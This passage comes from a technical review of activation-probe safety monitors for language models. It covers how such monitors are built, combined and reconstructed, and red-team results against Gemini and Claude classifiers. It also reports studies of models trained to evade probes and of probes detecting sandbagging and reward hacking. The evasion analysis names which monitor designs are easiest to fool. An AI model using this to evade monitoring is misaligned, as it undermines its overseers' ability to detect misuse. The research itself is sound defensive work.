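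The researchers then replaced the Safety Polytope's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. They clustered the unsafe examples in this new space and started one limit from the centre of each cluster. On Qwen3.5-9B, two limits were now best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies between 94.9% and 99%.

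The method picks the number of clusters by how well they separate from one another, so it could hardly have settled on fewer than two. The random-start tests also began at two. A single limit might have done almost as well on this model, but it did not on Ministral-8B, where Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy over the same categories rose from 76.8% with one limit to 82.5% with 40. Two limits can also be too few. For child abuse on Qwen2-1.5B, two limits reached 83.3%, while five limits with random starts reached 93.1%.

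A monitor for all 14 categories needs more limits than a monitor for one, and the researchers trained one with 36. With 4,096 entries and the conjectured constant, Daniely and Vardi's lower bound for reconstruction is about 5 steps for two limits and about 7 × 10^11 for 36. But if each alarm names the category, an outsider can split the problem into 14 smaller ones, most with two limits.

### Whether another shape fits better

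The same paper replaces flat limits with cones. The monitor flags a point that lies inside any of the cones, and training adjusts how wide each cone opens. A cone whose sides are 90 degrees from its axis is a halfspace, so flat limits are a special case.

For the monitor with 36 limits, cones raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.6%. Part of that gain is an artefact, because the flat limits' weight vectors differed in length by a factor of up to 3.5, which gave the limits unequal influence. The cone method rescales these vectors. The researchers also trained a separate monitor for each category on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. When both shapes started from the sparse autoencoder's clusters, cones were better in five categories, worse in five and equal in two. The largest gain was 1.7 points, in the child abuse category. On the base model, without instruction tuning, cones gained 4.6 points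 for violence, a category whose unsafe activations all point in very similar directions.

Nelson and colleagues' theory of evasion requires either the flagged or the unflagged region to be convex, so it doesn't cover a monitor that flags two narrow cones. The flagged region would be two separate cones and the unflagged region would be everything around them, and neither would be convex.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested curved boundaries of another kind. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds powers of further weighted sums:

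score = *w*₀ + *w* · *h* + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (*u*ₖᵣ · *h*)^*k*

Here *k* runs from 2 to 5 and *r* from 1 to 64. For an activation with 4,096 entries, each power needs about 262,000 weights, while a separate weight for every product of five entries would need about 10^16. Training adds one power at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so a developer can compute the linear part first and add the higher powers only for prompts where the answer is still unclear.

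The training data consisted of 86,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts that people or models wrote to get past safeguards. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The validation prompts came from the training collection, and the test prompts came from a separate set.

| Model | Linear probe, validation | Linear probe, test | Polynomial, test |
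|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by at most 1.35 points on the test set, although its accuracy was up to 10% higher for some kinds of harm. The linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts, so the choice of data mattered far more than the shape of the boundary.

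These results don't conflict with Sherstov's proof that some intersections of two halfspaces need a polynomial of very high degree, because the polynomials here had to match human judgements of harm, not the verdicts of a combined monitor.

### Correlated probes

The earlier examples of combining probes assumed independent errors and perpendicular weights. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each kind of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

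If the vectors have equal lengths, this means a typical probe lies about 13 degrees from the common direction, and two typical probes lie about 18 degrees apart. An activation that exceeds two such limits by 1 each is then only 1.01 from the safe region, compared with 1.41 if the probes were perpendicular. A safe-region monitor therefore gains almost no extra distance from several violations.

The common direction may come partly from the training data. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and every probe used ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the safe examples. Any difference between the harmful prompts as a group and Alpaca, including style, would push every probe in the same direction.

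The three probes from earlier, which each catch 90% of misuse and fire on 5% of innocent conversations, can illustrate the effect of correlated errors. In this example, 5% of innocent conversations are confusing, for instance because they discuss crime in a novel, and each probe fires on 80% of those. Similarly, 10% of misuse is well disguised, and each probe misses 80% of it. The probes' other errors are independent and occur just often enough to keep each probe's rates at 90% and 5%.

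| Rule | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated | Detection, independent | Detection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| All three fire | 0.0125% | 2.6% | 72.9% | 84.2% |
| At least two fire | 0.725% | 4.5% | 97.2% | 90.9% |
| At least one fires | 14.3% | 7.9% | 99.9% | 94.9% |

When probes are correlated, a monitor that requires all of them to fire catches more misuse but loses most of its advantage in false alarms. In a million conversations with 100 cases of misuse, it raises about 25,600 false alarms, compared with 125 without correlation, and only about one alarm in 300 is real.

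The angle between two probes does not determine how correlated their outputs are. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted one harm direction to the maximum of each activation entry across a prompt's tokens and another to the last token's activations. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still ranked prompts well when applied to the type of activations used to fit the other. A developer who wants probes with independent errors therefore has to measure how correlated their errors are.

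Strong correlation between probes also helps an outsider learn the monitor. If 55 probes point in nearly the same direction, a single halfspace may predict their combined verdict well, and fitting a good one on ordinary data is usually easy. The hardness proofs need halfspaces that a learner cannot merge in this way.

### Margins and the shape of the data

Researchers who test probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

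Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 12 small models using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The directions reached an average AUROC of 0.982 but detected only 79.7% of harmful prompts when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. A publicly available safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but detected 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the margin. If harmful and harmless scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 would put their centres about three standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch 74% of harmful prompts, close to the measured figure. About 6.5% of harmful prompts would score within a tenth of a standard deviation of the threshold, so the data would have no strict margin.

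Patel and Vempala's second algorithm tolerates this if few unflagged activations lie just outside the flagged region. The same example meets that condition well enough, since only 0.3% of harmless prompts fall within a tenth of a standard deviation below the threshold. If all 4,096 entries vary equally, that distance corresponds to a margin of about 0.0016. For three probes and an error of 10%, their formula then gives about e^300 steps with unknown constants set to 1, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

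Real activations can make the margin look even smaller, because the theorem measures it relative to the longest activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a few very large entries account for a disproportionate share of an activation's length and barely change from one input to the next. An outsider can remove much of this effect by subtracting the average activation first.

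The evidence on whether activations are Gaussian is mixed. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes hidden states as mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B failed a standard test for Gaussianity, and shows one layer with two peaks. A distribution with two peaks along any direction is also not log-concave, so the guarantee of Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm would not apply to it.

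Vempala's fast algorithm requires activations to be jointly Gaussian, so it would not be enough for each entry to be Gaussian on its own. The *Stratification* paper also finds that activations in seven models have nearly constant lengths. Both high-dimensional Gaussian data and Tiegel's parallel pancakes have this property, so it does not establish that the activations are Gaussian.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead models activations as a collection of local Gaussian regions, each varying mainly in a few directions of its own. An outsider could try to separate the regions and run a learning method for Gaussian data inside each, but no theorem here guarantees this works. Tiegel's pancakes are also a mixture of Gaussians, so this description doesn't establish that the monitor is easy to learn.

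### What the probes respond to

PAC learning assumes that a rule is tested on data from the same source as its training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also tested probes on data from other sources. They trained the probes to separate one collection of harmful prompts from Alpaca's ordinary instructions, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

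Further experiments tested possible causes. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them in the six cases tested. The probes also responded to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

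A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, with over 95% accuracy in most combinations. This weakens the case that verdicts are hard to predict. If a probe agrees with the labels on 98% of prompts and a word counter does so on 95%, the two disagree on at most 7%, so an outsider could reproduce most of the probe's verdicts on such data without seeing the activations.

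*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at ICML 2026, examines sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The researchers removed the tokens that openly revealed each behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, and had the probes score the rest. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. For these models, AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 before filtering.

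*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes could still tell harmful and harmless prompts apart, but the remaining cues led them to score the harmless ones higher nearly always. In a pilot study, training on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent made probes considerably more robust. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a similar weakness in probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test, which respond mostly to the standard format of benchmark questions.

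Some probes carry over to new data. Llorente-Saguer's directions, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, still worked on HarmBench and on harmless prompts with alarming words. As one precaution, Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation from the prompts. AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca's usually don't, so punctuation alone nearly separates the two datasets.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. They report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every score in a new dataset dropped by the same amount, accuracy on harmful prompts could fall to zero while AUROC stayed the same. The probe's direction would still be right, but its threshold would be wrong, and a deployed monitor needs both to be right. On Gemma-3, a direction fitted on the base model lost only 0.057 of AUROC when applied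 to the instruction-tuned version, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms dropped from 75% to 18%.

### Probes that found more than the text showed

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring of a task without doing what the developer wanted. The researchers found a direction by comparing average activations on simple artificial code examples. The ordinary internet texts that scored highest along it included a passage about computers built to do well only on speed tests. The passage contains no code, which is some evidence that the direction doesn't just detect code.

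Goodfire says its probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss and generalise well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, so false alarms matter far less in its tests than in ordinary chat traffic, where misuse is rare.

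*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares a probe with language models that read an agent's steps in BashArena, a test environment, and look for sabotage. On the same steps, the probe had a higher AUROC and caught more sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate than every text monitor, for every agent tested. This is hard to explain if probes detect only what is obvious from the text. The result is consistent with the filtering experiments, because a probe may use obvious wording when it is available and still detect something more in other settings. But both successes concern individual probes, so neither supports combining them.

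### Rules that are not polytopes

The theorems describe one verdict on one activation, but a conversation has many tokens, each with its own activation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of turning many tokens into one score. Averaging the activations keeps the probe linear, so the theorems apply to the averaged activation.

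Taking the highest score of any token instead places the same limit on every token, with the same weights. If the activations of all the tokens are joined into one long list, the unflagged region is still a polytope, with as many facets as tokens. The hardness proofs for many halfspaces don't cover this case, because they require halfspaces that face different ways, and here an outsider has only one set of weights to find. An attention probe, which learns to weight tokens based on their activations, has a curved boundary, so linear programming is no longer guaranteed to recover even a single probe.

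GAVEL's rules go further by letting different tokens satisfy different conditions. Suppose one probe fires when *x* ≥ 1, another fires when *y* ≥ 1, and the monitor flags a two-token conversation if each probe fires somewhere in it. It flags a conversation with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) in either order, but not the conversation halfway between those two orderings, where both tokens are (0.5, 0.5). The flagged region is therefore not convex. The unflagged region isn't convex either, because the monitor passes (2, 0) followed by (0, 0), and (0, 2) followed by (0, 0), but flags the conversation halfway between them, (1, 1) followed by (0, 0).

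Nelson and colleagues' evasion guarantees no longer apply to such a rule, and neither do Patel and Vempala's algorithm or Nazarov's bound on data near a polytope's boundary. Alman and colleagues' algorithm still covers the rule in principle, because it handles any yes/no function of halfspaces. But its running time is doubly exponential in the number of halfspaces, and each pair of probe and token counts as one, so three probes and 100 tokens make 300.

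The distance to the unflagged region also changes, because an evader now has to silence a probe at every token where it fires. If a probe fires at 25 tokens with a margin of 0.4 each, the total distance is √25 × 0.4 = 2. A probe that fires only once, with a margin of 1.1, is easier to silence. A long window therefore makes persistent concepts harder to suppress, and the rule is easiest to evade by suppressing a concept that appears briefly.

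Some monitors also depart from the theorems by using nonlinear detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues use a recurrent network to detect GAVEL's elements, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a wider move towards attention mechanisms and other designs beyond linear layers. With such detectors, the learning algorithms for halfspaces lose their guarantees, and a developer can no longer calculate a certified distance directly from the weights. The hardness proofs can still apply if the detectors are flexible enough to reproduce an intersection of halfspaces, because a method that learned all such detectors would have to learn those intersections too.

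An outsider who knows the Safety Polytope's encoder can apply it first and then face an ordinary polytope in 16,384 dimensions. But if an encoder output is exactly zero for some inputs and positive for others, its distribution is neither Gaussian nor log-concave, so the fast algorithms that assume one of those distributions lose their guarantees.

An evader also can't query arbitrary points in the encoder's space, because most of them don't correspond to any activation. The evader could query raw activations instead, but the safe region there may not be convex. It is convex if no limit gives an encoder output a negative weight, but Chen and colleagues' training procedure doesn't require that.

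## How probe monitors have held up in adversarial tests

The learning theorems assume that all activations come from one fixed source, and the theory of evasion assumes that the monitor reads the same model throughout. But attackers write unusual text, which can produce activations unlike those in the training data. Developers also fine-tune models, which changes the activations a given text produces. The theorems don't show how well a monitor performs under either change, so the evidence has to come from attacks on working monitors.

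The conclusions an adversarial test supports depend on what the attackers knew. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an attack as adaptive if it exploits knowledge of the monitor. Rewording a request each time the chat model refuses it is not adaptive in this sense, because the refusals come from the model, not the monitor.

### Known attacks and rewritten requests

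Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports tests of several probe designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe reads activations from one middle layer, and only while the model processes the user's input.

The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Every test set differed from the training data. For instance, the long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, while the probes in the table had been trained only on short prompts.

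| Test | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
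| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens, and one harmful sentence hardly changes an average over 900,000 of them. The chosen probe scores each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest score. It also passes activations through a small neural network and weights the tokens by their content, so its decision boundary is nonlinear.

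The chosen probe missed few published jailbreaks, but it missed 42.5% of the harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. A second model checked that the reply to each rewritten request was at least as harmful as the reply a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. This check excluded rewrites that passed the monitor only because they had become harmless.

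In an earlier, more adaptive version of the test, the attacking model had ten turns and learned after each one whether its attempt had passed the monitor and produced a harmful reply. This feedback didn't help, since ten independent first attempts succeeded more often. The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed 95% of the time if every request were equally easy to disguise, but some are harder, so the true figure is lower. Even so, these attackers gained more from trying again than from learning about the monitor.

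One of the other probes missed only 3.9% of the rewritten requests, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and 70% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Adding a second-stage classifier

Developers often use a probe to screen all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested this arrangement on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family in a 2025 study of low-compute monitors. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 inputs from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

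The researchers' best low-compute probe keeps a running average of token scores, in which the newest token counts for half, and uses the highest value the average reaches. After a series of zeros, one token with a score of 0.9 raises the average to 0.45, and a second such token raises it to 0.675. Sustained high scores therefore count for more than a single spike. The probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% of the guarded model's computation, but worse than one that used 9%. The researchers compared detectors over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% because they considered the detection rate at any single false-alarm rate too noisy.

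Running this probe before the largest classifier cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. For example, if the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the pair uses 5.1% as much as the classifier alone. At some settings, the pair performed slightly better than the classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two made different errors, so the probe screened out many of the classifier's false alarms but few real attacks.

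The red-teamers in that study had attacked other models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who fools the weak first stage doesn't have to fool the strong second stage, because a two-stage system of this kind flags a prompt only if both stages fire. This makes it an all-must-fire monitor with two members. The developer can compensate by setting the first stage's threshold low.

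Human attackers have since tested such a system directly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those cases, the system calculates

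score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both outputs are logits, which are positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50%. A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −1 give a weighted sum of 0.65, so a strongly positive probe logit can outweigh a negative classifier logit. If we plot the two logits on a plane, the flagged region is the overlap of two half-planes. In one, the probe logit reaches the threshold for the second stage, and in the other, the weighted sum reaches the threshold for refusal.

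Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for a month in a "shadow deployment", which records verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The red-teamers looked for one strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it drew answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's on a scoring guide.

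| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The probe-based system had the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but testers found too few to establish that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the system with a small and a larger classifier, the chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 independent attempts would be about 48%. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The guarded model and some of the questions also changed between tests. The reduction in compute is much clearer, and it came without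 any visible loss of robustness.

No red-teamer found an attack that got the probe-based system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. The paid red-teamers had not found one for the system that combines a small classifier with a larger one either, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

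Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much an evasion damages the behaviour it is meant to protect, which the theory of evasion leaves out. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that relied on splitting up requests and disguising replies. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Both losses were large, but they differed enough that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. These attacks were designed to fool classifiers that read text, so evading a probe could reduce accuracy by a different amount.

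Gemini's two-stage system passes prompts whose probe scores fall below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who gets below the lower threshold therefore faces no further check. One such system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlapped. For the setting with the fewest errors, the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

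The researchers prefer fixed thresholds to random ones, because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until a lenient threshold came up. Randomising a monitor can make it slightly harder to reconstruct, as Vorobeychik and Li showed, but may also make it easier to evade.

### All-must-fire monitors under attack

No published study appears to test a monitor that fires only when all of its separate concept probes fire against an adaptive attacker. The disguises that Rozenfeld and colleagues tried on GAVEL did not target particular elements, and the nine attack methods that Chen and colleagues used all predate the Safety Polytope. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* leaves adversarial robustness to future work.

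The red-teaming of Anthropic's probe and classifier comes closest to testing a conjunction of probes, since an attacker could have succeeded by evading only the probe. But both detectors respond to the same broad kind of harm, and the probe's threshold is low enough to send one exchange in 18 to the classifier. A monitor that combined probes for narrow concepts, with stricter thresholds, could be much easier to evade.

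*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested a fixed safe-region monitor against a stronger adversary, a training process that used the monitor's weights to push activations inside all 16 of its limits. The penalty for exceeding the limits fell to zero, while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. An all-must-fire monitor made from the same 16 detectors would also have let those activations through, because none of the detectors fired on them. This is evidence about training against known weights, and much weaker evidence about a user who can only send text.

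A conjunction of probes catches at most as many attacks as its weakest member, so tests of single probes put an upper limit on how many it can catch. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught 65% of the attacks chosen to lower its score, and a probe on a Mistral model caught none. On the same attacks, any conjunction that included the Llama probe would have caught at most 65%, and any that included the Mistral probe would have caught none.

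That limit depends on each probe keeping its threshold. Because AND reduces false alarms, a developer can use lower thresholds. A probe that catches 65% of targeted attacks at a strict threshold might catch many more at a lenient one. A fair test would set a single probe and a conjunction to the same false-alarm rate, then let attackers adapt to each.

Results for monitors that flag when any detector fires can't be applied to conjunctions, where extra detectors lower detection instead of raising it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies one such system, in which each extra detector fires if its score differs too much from the main classifier's. The measured gains levelled off as the number of detectors rose to three. The study did not test whether more detectors force an attacker to work harder.

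A system that combines a main classifier with detectors can stop an attacker who makes small changes. Near the detectors' limits, the attacker can move only in directions that trigger no alarm, and perhaps none of these lowers the main classifier's score.

### More layers and more evidence

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe that read every layer of the model missed fewer attacks than probes that read only some layers. They tested the probes on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming, with thresholds that allowed refusals on 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

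Averaging the probe's logit with the classifier's worked better than averaging the logits of two language-model classifiers. The probe and the classifier had trained on the same kind of data, but their scores were less correlated than those of the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test set, which probably makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. The experiment also used old attacks, so it doesn't show that an attacker would struggle to fool both detectors at once.

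An all-layer probe joins the activations of every layer into one vector, which has about 188,000 entries for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per layer. The probe is still a single halfspace, which is not hard to learn, so if reading more layers makes a probe harder to fool, there must be another reason.

A monitor can also require agreement between different parts of a text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every run of 16 tokens and is trained on the average of the eight highest scores. This is meant to avoid false alarms when a harmless conversation contains a few alarming technical terms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method raised detection by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes.

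This requirement is weaker than a conjunction because a high score for one run can compensate for a low score elsewhere. The runs also overlap, so a passage of 23 tokens can supply all eight runs. An attacker who suppresses a single run gains little. However, the researchers measured the improvement on existing attack data, not on attacks designed to defeat the new method.

In another test, models were adversarially fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters. Probes from the original models still separated harmful from harmless exchanges without retraining, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%. The fine-tuning taught the models to disguise their text but did not penalise them for high probe scores.

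### Retraining and secrecy

When a probe misses a new kind of attack, the developer can add examples of it to the training data. The Gemini researchers did this for long prompts. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks inside long ones, while the same design trained on long prompts missed 1.3%. The miss rate fell much less for rewritten requests, from 43% to 36%, and for attacks over several turns, from 36% to 29%. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much, and better probe designs achieved similar overall results when trained only on short prompts.

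Retraining probes can also help after the model has changed. When fine-tuning against fixed harmfulness probes made them useless, new probes trained from scratch could still detect harmfulness. But *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to avoid activation monitors can lower the scores even of monitors not used in the training. Monitors that use several layers or attention are more resistant but not immune.

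A developer may instead try to make an attacker's practice copy of the monitor unreliable. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. An attacker who knows the design can build a copy with a different key and tune attacks against it, but those attacks may fail on the real monitor. The study excludes attackers who can query the real monitor, so it doesn't address whether they could reconstruct it from its verdicts.

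### Keeping monitors out of the training signal

Some researchers argue that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique" because the model may learn to evade the tool without changing its behaviour, as happened in the experiments with fixed probes.

Experiments with continually updated probes are the main evidence against a complete ban on training with probes. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 when training used one linear probe at each of 16 layers, and to 0.75 when it used a safe-region monitor made of several linear probes at each layer. The model's scores on tests of general ability did not fall. Using several probes per layer therefore improved the training signal, but this doesn't show that the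 combination would be harder for a user to evade.

The results for harmfulness were more mixed. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or produced garbled text, so part of the drop in harmfulness came from useless replies. But an attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse changed their harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, while it raised the standard Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

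After this training, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. They detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models. A developer could therefore train against one set of probes and audit the model with new ones. But the new probes were tested only on held-out examples of the same data they were trained on, and the researchers acknowledge that none of their jailbreak attacks adapted to the probe training.
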